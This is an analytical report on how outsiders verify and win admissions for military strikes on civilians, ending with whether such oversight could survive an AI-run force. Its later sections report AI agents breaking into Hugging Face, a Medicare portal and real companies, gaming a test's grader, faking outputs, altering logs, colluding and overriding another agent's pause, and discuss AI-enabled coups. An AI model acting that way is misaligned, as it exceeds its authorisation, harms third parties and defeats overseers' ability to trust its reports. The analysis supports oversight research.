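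In late November, Human Rights Watch found that the likely cause was a rocket-propelled munition of a kind Palestinian armed groups commonly use, and that a large air-dropped bomb was highly unlikely. It could not confirm the ministry's toll, which looked too high for the visible damage. Forensic Architecture, a research group at Goldsmiths, University of London, has continued to dispute the Israeli account. Nobody has publicly produced a munition remnant that would settle the question.

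Outsiders correctly reported the explosion and its place and time from the start, but got the attribution and the toll wrong, mainly because journalists repeated an interested party's claims before anyone had checked them. The corrections also came largely from outsiders, some of them at the same newspapers. Even so, any force accused of striking a hospital can now cite Al-Ahli, and a fair-minded listener has some reason to wait for evidence from the crater, the remnants and the flight paths, which takes days to gather. That listener should not ignore later findings because of one early error.

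### When an overseer can believe an alarm

A legislator who hears about a strike usually cannot examine the crater and has to decide how far to believe the person reporting it. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) uses a mathematical model to work out when an overseer can learn from a fire alarm raised by someone whose motives are uncertain. That person must know something the overseer does not. The overseer can then learn from the report if the person wants similar things, visibly gives something up to speak, or faces a penalty for lying. Their later book, *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998), gives more weight to verification, the chance that someone will check the claim.

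A liar would be less likely than an honest villager to travel for days and risk arrest to report a death. Airwars would lose its reputation if it invented victims. Iranian state media do not share the US Congress's interests and face little penalty there for lying, so an American legislator has good reason to believe them only when someone else can check what they publish. The satellite restrictions therefore matter even when witnesses can still speak, because they remove a means of checking, which most hurts the witnesses whom the overseer trusts least.

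Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, can put numbers on the three tactics. Suppose a legislator starts with a 10 per cent belief that an alleged strike took place, which is odds of 1 to 9. A video then appears. If the strike happened, there was an 80 per cent chance that such a video would surface. If it did not, there was a 1 per cent chance that somebody would post a misleading one. The video is therefore 80 times likelier if the strike happened, and the legislator multiplies the odds by 80:

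odds = (1 ÷ 9) × 80 = 80 to 9, or about 90 per cent

If forgery became so easy that a misleading video appeared in 20 per cent of the cases in which no strike took place, a video would be only four times as likely to appear after a strike as without one.

| Evidence | Odds that the strike happened | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One item, when fakes are rare | 80 to 9 | 90% |
| One item, when fakes are common | 4 to 9 | 31% |
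| Two independent items, when fakes are common | 16 to 9 | 64% |
| Three independent items, when fakes are common | 64 to 9 | 88% |

These figures are invented, but they show why investigators look for different kinds of evidence. Three items nearly make up for the damage that forgery does to each one, but only if they are independent. Three copies of one video, or three pictures from the same news agency, count as one item. A resident's video, a satellite image and a hospital record are much closer to being independent, since a forger would have to fake each one separately.

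In this calculation, forgery lowers the value of each item. Casting doubt lowers the legislator's belief just as much, even if fakes are still rare, because it persuades the legislator to use 4 when the right figure is 80. Withholding satellite images can remove the third item, which brings the probability back down from 88 per cent to 64.

Cutting off evidence also makes missing footage a weaker sign that no strike happened. With the internet working and fakes rare, four strikes in five would produce a video, so the absence of one should lower the legislator's belief from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent. If a shutdown means that only one strike in ten produces a video, its absence should lower the belief only to about 9 per cent. A legislator who dismisses an allegation from inside a blackout because nobody has posted footage is giving that absence too much weight.

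## How long do outside findings take, and when do officials admit them?

An overseer who wants several independent pieces of evidence before believing an alarm has to wait while people find them. The full wait runs from the harm to a remedy, such as an apology, a payment, a punishment or a change of practice. It has four stages:

1. From the harm to the first report, which mostly depends on surviving witnesses and working phones.
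2. From the report to a verified finding, which depends on images, documents and access to the site. Khan's Pentagon files took more than four years.
3. From the finding to an official admission, which the armed force controls.
4. From the admission to a remedy, which a government or a court controls.

The table gives the time from the harm to the end of the second and third stages for seven attacks. An outside finding here means published evidence that identified the force responsible or refuted its account.

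| Attack | Deaths | Harm to outside finding | Harm to admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Central Kitchen convoy, Gaza, April 2024 | 7 | Less than a day | 1 day |
| Drone strike, Kabul, August 2021 | 10 | 12 days | 19 days |
| Rescue workers, Rafah, March 2025 | 15 | 12 to 13 days | 13 days for a false claim, 28 days for errors |
| UN building, Deir al-Balah, Gaza, March 2025 | 1 | 5 days | 36 days |
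| Air strikes, Baghuz, Syria, March 2019 | About 70, including dozens of civilians | 2 years 8 months | 2 years 8 months, for four civilians |
| Air strike, Hawija, Iraq, June 2015 | At least 70 | 4 years 4 months | 4 years 5 months |
| School, Minab, February 2026 | At least 156 | 8 days | None yet |

These cases are unusually well documented, so they are a poor guide to the typical wait. Airwars recorded at least 30 incidents in the US bombing of Yemen in spring 2025, and the Pentagon had accepted three of them by August 2026. Because that is fewer than half, the median wait for that campaign was already at least about 15 months. Averaging only the admitted cases would understate the wait.

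### Kabul: a reversal in 19 days

In late August 2021, during the U.S. evacuation from Kabul airport, an attack there killed 13 American service members and more than 100 civilians. Intelligence reports warned that ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of the Islamic State group, would use a white Toyota Corolla in its next attack. U.S. Central Command (2021) later said in a briefing that its drones, as many as six at once, followed such a car for eight hours on 29 August. The operators thought the items they saw men loading were explosives. At 4:53 pm a missile hit the car in a courtyard, killing ten members of one family, seven of them children.

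Central Command said that day that it was assessing whether civilians had died but had "no indications at this time". On 1 September General Mark Milley, the country's most senior officer, called the attack a "righteous strike". By then, some staff involved had known for days that it had probably killed civilians. The Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours* describes internal records that the New York Times obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. One witness learned of possible civilian deaths about 20 minutes after the strike, and within three hours analysts believed that three children were dead.

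Outsiders worked out what had been in the car. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for Nutrition & Education International, a California-based charity. His colleagues told Times reporters that he filled large water canisters at the office each morning. Christoph Koettl told GIJN that the reporters asked for pictures of the canisters and learned that the charity had security cameras. The cameras had recorded part of the day that the drones had watched, and the "explosives" were water. The Times published its video investigation on 10 September, and The Washington Post and CNN also ran investigations.

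On 17 September General Frank McKenzie, the head of Central Command, called the strike a mistake and apologised. He had opened his inquiry within 24 hours of the strike, without prompting from the press, but he acknowledged that it had used "some of the stuff The New York Times did". The military might have reached the same answer alone, but it is less clear that it would have done so within three weeks, or in public, after its leaders had repeatedly defended the strike.

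McKenzie still maintained that the compound where the drones had first picked up the car was an ISIS-K site. GIJN reports that Koettl's team soon identified the supposed safe house as a family home. In November the Air Force inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reported on a 45-day review. He had interviewed 29 people, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) quotes his conclusion that there had been an "aggregate process breakdown" but no violation of the law. Straight Arrow News' *No misconduct found, no troops disciplined in Afghanistan drone strike* (2021) reports that officials said a month later that nobody would be disciplined.

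The family's remedy took far longer than the admission. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. pledges to pay relatives of Afghan civilians killed in drone strike* (2021) reported on 15 October that the Pentagon had committed to condolence payments, which express sympathy without accepting fault. The Intercept's *The U.S. Still Owes Money to Family of 10 Afghans It Killed* (2023) found the money still unpaid 19 months later. When Drop Site News asked about it after some relatives had moved to the United States, the Pentagon replied only that it "continues to take steps". Resettlement went better. The ACLU, an American civil liberties group that represented the survivors, counted 140 people resettled by the strike's second anniversary, with two families still waiting.

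### Rafah: a dead paramedic's phone

Before dawn on 23 March 2025, Israeli soldiers lying in ambush near Rafah, in southern Gaza, fired on an ambulance they took for a Hamas police car. They then fired on the rescue convoy that came to help its crew, and finally on a marked United Nations vehicle. They killed 15 people: eight from the Palestine Red Crescent, six from Gaza's civil defence service and one from the UN. Soldiers covered the bodies with sand, and a bulldozer crushed the vehicles.

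Rescue organisations knew almost at once that their crews were missing, but they had to negotiate with the army for several days before they could reach the site safely. They found the bodies about a week after the shooting, according to The Irish Times' *Israeli military says review into killing of Gaza aid workers* (2025). The army therefore controlled much of the delay before outsiders could examine anything.

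The army acknowledged on 28 March that it had fired on the ambulances. On 31 March it said the vehicles had been "advancing suspiciously" without headlights or emergency signals. It also claimed to have killed nine militants but named only one (Krämer and Balousha, 2025, *Israel under scrutiny over Palestinian medics' deaths*).

A phone recovered with the body of Rifaat Radwan, one of the paramedics, held a video more than six minutes long, filmed from inside an ambulance. It shows clearly marked vehicles with their emergency lights flashing, then rescue workers in reflective clothing getting out before the gunfire starts. The New York Times reported on the video on the evening of Friday 4 April, according to the Jerusalem Post, or on 5 April, according to other outlets. Michigan Public's *Palestinian medics say a video of Gaza rescue crews under fire* (2025) reports that the Red Crescent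 released the video that Saturday. By that evening, an Israeli military official had told reporters that some of the soldiers' first accounts were "mistaken".

The correction took about a day because the army had already admitted that its troops had fired, so nobody had to identify a weapon or an aircraft. The video only had to refute one claim, and anyone watching it could see the lights.

On 20 April the General Staff Fact-Finding and Assessment Mechanism, an internal body, reported its conclusions. The IDF's *Summary of the Examination Into the Incident Involving Rescue Teams and Vehicles* (2025) lists surveillance footage, radio recordings and interviews with the troops among its evidence. *Admitting ‘errors,’ IDF fires officer over killing of 15 rescue workers* (Fabian, 2025) reports the findings that the officer who led the ambush had misidentified the fire engine as an ordinary truck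 and that firing on the UN vehicle had broken the rules. The army dismissed the officer for a "partial and inaccurate" report and censured his brigade commander.

The army denied hiding the killings, saying its soldiers had marked the grave and told the UN where to find it. It also said they had let other ambulances pass earlier that night. The Red Crescent called the findings "full of lies". The army still described six of the dead as Hamas operatives, without publishing evidence. It said the shooting at the convoy lasted about three minutes, although Krämer and Balousha report more than five minutes of gunfire on the video. A paramedic who survived might have helped settle these points, but the army was still holding him.

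The Rafah case shows that insider reports can be false. Soldiers had stood beside the vehicles and realised they had shot unarmed people, yet the false claim about the lights came from their testimony. The army's inquiry began to correct the record only after outsiders published the video.

### Hawija: four years to name the air force

In June 2015 the Royal Netherlands Air Force bombed an Islamic State car-bomb factory in Hawija, a town in northern Iraq. The explosives inside blew up and destroyed much of the surrounding neighbourhood. The strike killed at least 70 civilians and injured hundreds, according to *Civilian harm mitigation in large-scale combat operations* (Karlshoej-Pedersen, Lewis and Dorsey, 2025).

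News of the disaster spread within about a day, but residents could not tell which member of the US-led Coalition had sent the aircraft. The Dutch government knew and did not say. In October 2019 the newspaper NRC and the broadcaster NOS reported that the bombs were Dutch, and the defence minister confirmed it to parliament less than three weeks later, on 4 November. The admission came more than four years after the bombing, and almost all of that time passed before the press identified the Netherlands.

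Airwars reported in March 2020 that newly released documents showed the Dutch had known of a possible high risk to civilians at Hawija. Parliament asked for an inquiry, and the government set one up that year under a former justice minister, Winnie Sorgdrager. Her commission reported in January 2025, nine and a half years after the bombing. Among other failings, it found that the planners had misunderstood the area around the target, that intelligence and oversight had been weak, and that victims had received too little reparation. By April 2025 the government had apologised, according to Airwars.

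Other allies have kept the same kind of secret for longer. The Danish armed forces began a formal review of civilian harm from the 2011 NATO air campaign in Libya in January 2024, after an investigation by Airwars and the Danish news outlet Altinget.

Late findings can still change practice. Since 2021 the Dutch defence ministry has met regularly with academics and civil society groups to improve how it prevents and responds to civilian harm. In March 2025 it published a large review of allegations from the war against the Islamic State group. In a 2026 comparison of three countries, Airwars found major improvements in the Netherlands.

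### What the quick admissions had in common

Clear images helped in the three quickest cases. Photographs of the World Central Kitchen cars, with the charity's logo beside the hole in one roof, circulated within hours. Israel's prime minister acknowledged the next day that Israeli forces had hit the convoy, and the IDF published its *Conclusion of the investigation of the General Staff Fact-Finding and Assessment Mechanism* (2024) on 5 April. All three cases also received heavy coverage. Such coverage is rare, and a week after the Kabul apology Airwars argued that hundreds of other events deserved the same review.

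Named victims matter because officials often answer an allegation by saying that the dead were fighters. The victims in the four quickest cases all had an employer, which is more useful than a name. Ahmadi worked for a charity, the Rafah dead for rescue services and the UN, and the man killed at Deir al-Balah for the UN. An employer can say who someone was and why they were there, and has staff whose job is to call governments and reporters. The parents of a child killed in Sanaa usually have no such help. Four cases are few, and journalists may choose to investigate aid workers' deaths because they are easier to document, but the pattern is consistent with credibility driving admissions.

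Each of the four cases also had an office that was required to respond. At Kabul, Central Command had to investigate once it received a report of civilian deaths. In Gaza, the army's fact-finding mechanism examined all three attacks. After 36 days, the IDF (2025) publicly attributed the Deir al-Balah death to its own tank fire.

These conditions do not guarantee an admission. Minab had footage, worldwide coverage, a list of 157 names and a formal Pentagon inquiry, but no admission followed. One plausible reason is that an admission would be more politically damaging than it was in the Kabul case. McKenzie could attribute the Kabul deaths to an intelligence error in a war that was already over, whereas an admission about Minab would contradict the president's statements about a war still in the news.

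The best evidence about the Baghuz strike was inside the U.S. military. On 18 March 2019, American aircraft bombed a crowd near the Syrian town, and an analyst watching drone video in Qatar typed "Who dropped that?" into a secure chat, according to GIJN. The Times published the story in November 2021, using confidential documents and accounts from people who had worked on the case. Central Command then acknowledged four civilian deaths but said it could not tell how many of the other dead were civilians. The Pentagon ordered a new high-level investigation.

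Armed forces also tend to admit only what the evidence forces them to. The Israeli army dropped its claim about the lights, which the video refuted, but kept its claim about six Hamas operatives, which no video could test. The New York Times found that when the Pentagon publicly acknowledged failings, it usually described them as unfortunate, unavoidable and uncommon. An outside alarm may therefore lead a force to admit the facts quickly but still leave the force to explain them.

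### The offices that receive allegations

A survivor's complaint leads to nothing unless someone has a duty to receive it, open a file and reply. The United States came closest to creating such a system in 2022, when the Pentagon published its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan after the Kabul strike and the Times investigation of US air wars. A 2023 instruction made much of the plan standing policy. The two documents called for a dedicated office to manage data and lessons on civilian harm, new staff positions, and senior leaders responsible for the work.

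Karlshoej-Pedersen and colleagues argue that such work saves lives. They report that US forces in Afghanistan and Iraq tracked allegations, studied the causes and changed their training and procedures, and that civilian casualties fell without apparent harm to the mission or to American troops. The three are not neutral, since two hold posts at Airwars and the third, Larry Lewis, did some of the original analysis for the US military. They concede that the evidence comes from slower wars and that the methods will be harder to apply in large-scale combat.

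The Trump administration cut most of the staff in 2025, before the war with Iran. Airwars' comparison, published in May 2026, describes a broad American retreat from commitments to protect civilians. Outside groups can still send the Pentagon allegations, but far fewer people are available to check them, so answers are likely to take longer.

Britain has had fewer civilian harm procedures to cut. The Ministry of Defence commissioned a study of how it handles civilian harm, completed in November 2025, but released only a summary. The Ceasefire Centre for Civilian Rights' *UK MoD review recommends strengthening procedures on civilian harm mitigation and response* reports that the ministry has no central register of allegations, no formal system for tracking civilian harm and no formal procedure for investigating it. The arrangements for making amends that it used in Iraq and Afghanistan have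 fallen into disuse. The study also concluded that preventing civilian harm is "deeply embedded in UK defence culture", a claim that is hard to test without a register.

Britain claims to have killed one civilian in the war against the Islamic State group, but the ministry does not systematically record allegations, so it will have few to confirm. Airwars' challenge to the secrecy around that death reached a tribunal hearing only at the end of 2023, more than five years after the strike. The ministry's study recommends tracking allegations, formalising investigations, using more open-source material after strikes and reviving the system of amends. The first steps include a costing exercise and a discussion group.

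### Findings against the pace of a bombing campaign

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war on Iran. Outsiders took eight days to identify an American missile at Minab. At the first-day rate, US forces would hit about 8,000 more targets in eight days. This is an upper bound, because the rate fell after the opening assault.

A simple model gives a sense of how much the fall matters. Suppose, for illustration, that the number of targets dropped by a fifth each day. After n days the total would be:

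targets = 5,000 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ)

| Wait | Example of a wait this long | Targets at a constant 1,000 a day | Targets if the rate falls by a fifth each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | Staff learn of possible civilian deaths in Kabul | 14 | 14 |
| 3 hours | Analysts believe three children died in Kabul | 125 | 125 |
| 8 days | Outsiders identify the missile at Minab | 8,000 | 4,200 |
| 19 days | Central Command admits the Kabul mistake | 19,000 | 4,900 |
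| 28 days | Israeli army reports on Rafah | 28,000 | 5,000 |

The falling rate roughly halves the eight-day figure, but it also means that most of the bombing is over by then. In this model the campaign hits 5,000 targets, 83 per cent of them in the first eight days. An outside finding on the ninth day can influence only the remaining 17 per cent, and an admission after 19 days can influence almost nothing.

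Most of those targets would be ordinary military sites, so the figures do not measure harm. If one entry in 1,000 were as out of date as the one for the Minab school, the force would hit about eight sites with outdated entries in eight days at the constant rate, and about four at the falling rate. Identifying the missile would not have been enough to spare them, because somebody also had to know that an old database entry was the cause. That information came from officials a few days later.

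People inside the force, who have the live video, account for the short waits at the top of the table. Their speed helps only if they can stop or correct something. In Kabul, analysts believed that children had died, but the top U.S. military officer still defended the strike three days later.

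## Could outsiders replace insiders if AI ran the force?

Because people were watching the drone's video, analysts concluded within three hours that children had died in Kabul. In an AI-run force, software would analyze the video, choose the target and fire, and the people on the ground might be the only ones who knew what had happened. Outsiders would have to do more of the investigating, with less help from insiders.

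Some insiders would remain. Former senior US officers now work for Palantir, according to the Los Angeles Times, and some sit in Central Command's headquarters in Tampa, where they keep the Maven targeting software running. An AI-run force would need many people like them, as well as developers to train its models, maintainers to rearm its drones and commanders to set its objectives. Most of these people would know about the system but very little about particular strikes. A maintainer could see that a drone had come back without its missile, but not what the missile had hit. A developer might know that an update had changed how the software recognises fighters without knowing that a family had died because of it.

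The change could come gradually. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes AI in US forces as already spanning a range of increasing autonomy, which affects how people take part in decisions. Staff could keep their jobs for years while seeing less and less of what the force does.

### The case that outsiders could manage

People on the ground would still see the harm, whether a person or an AI had ordered it. Outsiders detected and located the Minab strike with almost no help from officials, and the villagers of Tokhar could list far more dead than the US military had estimated.

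However, this argument does not cover fighting in places where nobody else is present, and machines that need no crew could fight there more often. Cheap drones could also carry out many of the small attacks that outsiders tend to miss.

Soldiers rarely report wrongdoing anyway. In March 1968 American soldiers killed several hundred villagers at My Lai in Vietnam, in front of many of their comrades. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot who had landed between the soldiers and a group of villagers, reported the killings that day, but the inquiry that followed covered them up. The public learned of the massacre 20 months later, after Ron Ridenhour, a former soldier who had heard about it from men who were there, wrote to members of Congress and the journalist Seymour Hersh investigated.

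My Lai also shows that very few people need to speak. Suppose 40 people see the video of an unlawful strike and each has a 2 per cent chance of telling an outsider. The chance that at least one of them tells is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55 per cent. If only three people see it, the chance falls to 6 per cent, and each would have to be about 12 times as likely to talk to bring it back to 55. Members of a unit influence one another, so their chances of speaking are not independent. Still, a force that removes most of its witnesses loses most of this protection, even if hardly any of them would have spoken. It also loses some deterrence, because a commander who suspects that somebody might talk has a reason to hold back.

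Machines might make up for this by keeping better records than soldiers do. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, argued in 2010 that robots working beside soldiers could monitor everyone's conduct objectively and report violations. An autonomous drone could store its video, the data it used and the score it gave to each possible target. Recent incidents at AI companies are the best available test of whether such records could replace witnesses.

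### What records showed in the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found an intruder in its computer systems. It took three days to discover the intruder, according to MyJoyOnline. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) attributed the intrusion to a system of autonomous AI agents, but the company did not know which AI model the system used.

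OpenAI did not know at first that its own agents were responsible. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to find out whether the break-in had affected its data. Two days later, an internal security alert led staff to the company's own agents. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability, and no person had directed the attack, according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Staff linked the agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July, and OpenAI announced the link the next day.

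The victim had detected the harm, but it was OpenAI's own investigation that linked the attack to OpenAI. Explaining the attack required OpenAI's internal records. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

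The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated marking worked, so that they could get it to accept answers obtained by cheating. Media accounts had commonly described the break-in as an attempt to steal the answers, but the reviewers found that the agents could already produce them. Hugging Face could see what the intruder had done on its servers, but it would have struggled to establish the motive from that alone.

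In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had faked some of the output, though only in small tests. The agents also altered some action logs, but Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports no sign that they succeeded in editing the authoritative records, and they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. The transcripts were so long that the reviewers used AI tools for much of the reading, and they describe those tools as often unreliable.

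OpenAI also decided what the reviewers could examine. It limited them mostly to one week of activity and could remove any non-public information from their report. METR states that, apart from the cases it marks, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. It also admits that some of its drafting decisions reflected a worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, said that such groups have access entirely at OpenAI's discretion and want to stay on good terms with the company (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*).

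Keeping full records did not ensure that anyone read them in time. One team at OpenAI noticed some of the agents' unauthorised activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not grasp its significance. The 2019 note about the Minab school was in a system that the people choosing targets did not use.

### Other intrusions, and how far the analogy holds

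Three more cases became public in the following months.

| Where the agents intruded | Did the owner notice unaided? | How the link to the developer came out |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Yes, in about three days | OpenAI found it in its own systems |
| Three organisations, from April 2026 | No, in the two cases where Anthropic reached the owner | Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs |
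| Australian Medicare statistics portal, June 2026 | No | OpenAI found it in a later review and emailed the agency |
| German programming wiki, for about two months in 2026 | Yes, moderators were deleting pages by June | Outside researchers studied public edits, and OpenAI confirmed it after Reuters reported the story |

The Medicare case shows how slow an alarm can be even when the responsible party raises it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the timeline from government emails. An agent asked to research medical spending broke into the portal on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, and on 10 September the company emailed a public tip-off inbox, where staff found the message a day later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health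 portal* (2026) reports that the government would also investigate why its own systems had missed the breach. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email.

Outsiders did best with the wiki, because the agents had left traces on a public website. A group of independent researchers, the Nightingale collective, found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents, and about half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. The activity stopped abruptly after visits to the site from sources linked to the company. The researchers inferred that OpenAI staff had probably found out and shut the agents down. Unnamed employees then told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them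 to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. Nolan notes that OpenAI's statement did not address when it had learned of the activity, so the insiders again supplied what the public evidence could only suggest.

These incidents probably understate how well outsiders would detect harm in a war, since a family notices a dead relative more readily than a company notices a copied file. But they make attribution look easier than it would be in a war, because in three of the four cases the developer searched its own records and then chose to tell the victims. OpenAI and Anthropic had not ordered the intrusions and could gain some credit by admitting them. A force at war may have ordered the attack, can classify the records and has an enemy who will use any admission against it. Nobody can know how many similar intrusions have gone undetected.

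Incidents would also be harder to explain in an AI-run force if its models did not reason in readable words. OpenAI found that the written reasoning of its newer model, Astra, reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour than that of its predecessor. The amount of material is another obstacle. Khan's Pentagon files came to a few thousand pages, which a newspaper could read, whereas OpenAI has been spending more than 500,000 US dollars a day on AI models to help it search about 50 petabytes of data for incidents.

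AI can at least speed up the outsiders' analysis. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which it said would usually take days. Similar tools might reduce Airwars' backlog by collecting posts about the same strike and matching names. But the safety filters on commercial AI services could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked Hugging Face's requests, so the company had to use a model on its own computers. The same filters could block investigators who work with pictures of weapons and corpses. Faster analysis also would not have helped much with the air strikes at Baghuz, where the best evidence stayed inside the US military for more than two years.

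### What outsiders would lose

The biggest loss would be the insiders who can explain a strike, as unnamed officials did after Minab. *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), an interview published by the Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, argues that AI could make inquiries into targeting mistakes considerably more complex because the output of AI targeting systems is hard to explain, audit or trace.

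Investigators could test an AI model in a way they cannot test a colonel's fading memory. They could run the same model on the same data with one item changed, such as the date of a map, and see whether it still chose the school. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside investigators of AI incidents to be able to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour, see complete transcripts and interview staff. An armed force would have to allow all of this. The interviews would still matter, because a rerun cannot show why somebody set the system up as they did or whether anyone had complained.

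An AI-run force would also have few people to defect or be captured. In May 2015, when Moscow denied having troops in eastern Ukraine, Ukrainian forces captured two Russian soldiers there. The men told international monitors that they were serving in a Russian military unit, while Russia said they had left the army. A captured drone can partly replace a prisoner. Examiners can read its serial numbers, trace its chips to a supplier and sometimes recover flight data, but they are unlikely to learn from it who approved the mission or what other drones were doing.

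Soldiers also incriminate themselves. When the Rapid Support Forces, a Sudanese paramilitary group, captured the city of El Fasher in October 2025, its fighters posted videos of themselves killing people, which investigators used to identify perpetrators. If AI replaced the fighters, it would not post trophy videos, and investigators would lose this source of evidence.

Attribution would be harder if several forces flew the same machines. Russia builds its own version of Iran's Shahed-136 attack drone, and the United States has fielded a drone modelled on it, so wreckage with that outline could come from any of the three. Smaller fragments may still distinguish them if enough survive the explosion. Radar tracks would often show which force was responsible, but governments hold most of them.

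Operations would probably outpace investigations by even more than they do now. Errors could also spread faster. The Kabul drone crew mistook water canisters for explosives once, but if every drone in a force ran the same model, the mistake could recur wherever people load water into a car. Repeated errors would help investigators slightly, because a dozen similar deaths reveal a pattern that a single death does not. One correction could then prevent more deaths of that kind, but only after those dozen people had been killed.

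The force might also control the networks and satellites that outsiders use. The US government got Planet to withhold images for a long time by asking. An AI-run force could go further by cutting phone service around a target and using software to find and remove footage soon after residents post it. This would be hard abroad, where foreign companies own satellites and people can carry files across a border, but much easier at home if the force worked for a government that regulates the phone companies.

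### Would anything refuse an order?

Some insiders refuse to take part in wrongdoing, which can matter more than reporting it afterwards. During the August 1991 coup in Moscow, members of an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. Human Rights Watch argued in *Losing Humanity*, its 2012 report on autonomous weapons, that machines would remove this check, because a ruler who used them against the population would not have to fear his troops turning on him.

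In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that people who seize power have always needed others to cooperate. AI could do the work of those others. They identify three main dangers: AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, systems with hidden loyalties that testers fail to find, and a small group's exclusive access to the most powerful systems. Their argument covers AI in general and is a forecast, since nobody has yet seized a state this way.

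One person's refusal to follow an order helps only if the leadership can't quickly find someone else who will. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army group into Beijing against the protesters around Tiananmen Square. The army replaced him, and troops killed hundreds of people or more.

Researchers disagree about whether to keep people in the force or build machines that can refuse orders. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that each country might benefit from insisting that its adversaries keep humans in control, even if it distrusts those humans, as long as it considers fully autonomous systems without human compassion more dangerous. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) proposes a complete ban on AI systems that issue battlefield commands to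 human soldiers. Soldiers who took orders from software could still testify to what they had done, but they might know no more than the victims about the reason for it.

Some computer scientists have instead worked on machines that disobey. *Whistleblowing and the machine* reviews this work, including Coman and Muñoz-Avila's idea of a "rebel agent", which may refuse a goal or plan that conflicts with its own motivation. The review also raises the concern that once an organisation runs its affairs through software, its human members may have no way to disobey. An officer today can delay an order by failing to pass it on, but could not do so if the order went straight from a minister to a drone.

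The company incidents offer some evidence on whether AI agents stop when they should. According to OpenAI, one agent wrote that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused, but another agent then sent it a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three models that broke into real companies during tests that Anthropic had told them were simulations. The oldest carried on after recognising that a company's systems were real. Another correctly suspected that it was on the open internet but then reasoned that it was in a simulation after all. The newest stopped by itself once it had evidence that its target was real, though later than Anthropic would have liked. Anthropic cautions that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

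Training might make such stopping more reliable, but the force would decide whether to give its models that training. A model that refused too often would also be easier to remove than a soldier. Its owner could retrain it overnight, whereas Hugh Thompson could still tell investigators in 1969 what he had seen at My Lai.

### Five test cases

The table below applies the five tasks to five kinds of wrongdoing in an AI-run force, assuming outsiders have no help from anyone inside.

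| Case | Detecting | Locating | Attributing | Explaining | Getting a response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken strike on a school | Yes | Yes | Usually | In part | Sometimes |
| Gradual loosening of targeting rules | Late, from many strikes | Yes, for each strike | Usually | No | Seldom |
| Attack with no survivors | Only if it is large or leaves visible traces | Sometimes | Rarely | No | Unlikely |
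| Falsified reports to commanders | The harm, but seldom the falsehood | Yes, for the strike | Usually | No | Possibly, from the deceived commanders |
| Force preparing to obey a faction | Hardly at all before it acts | No | Only afterwards | No | Possibly from nobody |

If an AI-run force struck a school by mistake, outsiders could investigate it almost as well as they did at Minab, but they would find it much harder to show that an old database entry was the cause. They could infer that the force was using old maps if it had hit several buildings that had changed use in recent years, but not from a single strike. The Asser Institute notes that targeting platforms have functions to flag the age of their data. Outsiders could not tell whether staff had switched such a function off, ignored its warning or never set it up.

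**A gradual loosening of targeting rules.** Outsiders would need a long time to notice the effect of a modest change. Suppose that 10 per cent of strikes killed civilians before the change and 15 per cent do so after it. The number of strikes that investigators would need to examine from each period, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, is roughly:

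n = 7.84 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ (0.15 − 0.10)² ≈ 680

Khan and Gopal's ground survey took about 18 months and covered 103 sites. Even a survey of 680 strikes would not establish why the rate had risen.

In April 2024 six Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news outlet, about an AI system called Lavender that marked suspected militants in Gaza. Some said that early in the war the army had allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant it attacked. The army disputed their account. Outsiders had already recorded many houses that Israel had bombed with families inside, but they could not tell from the rubble how many civilian deaths the army permitted.

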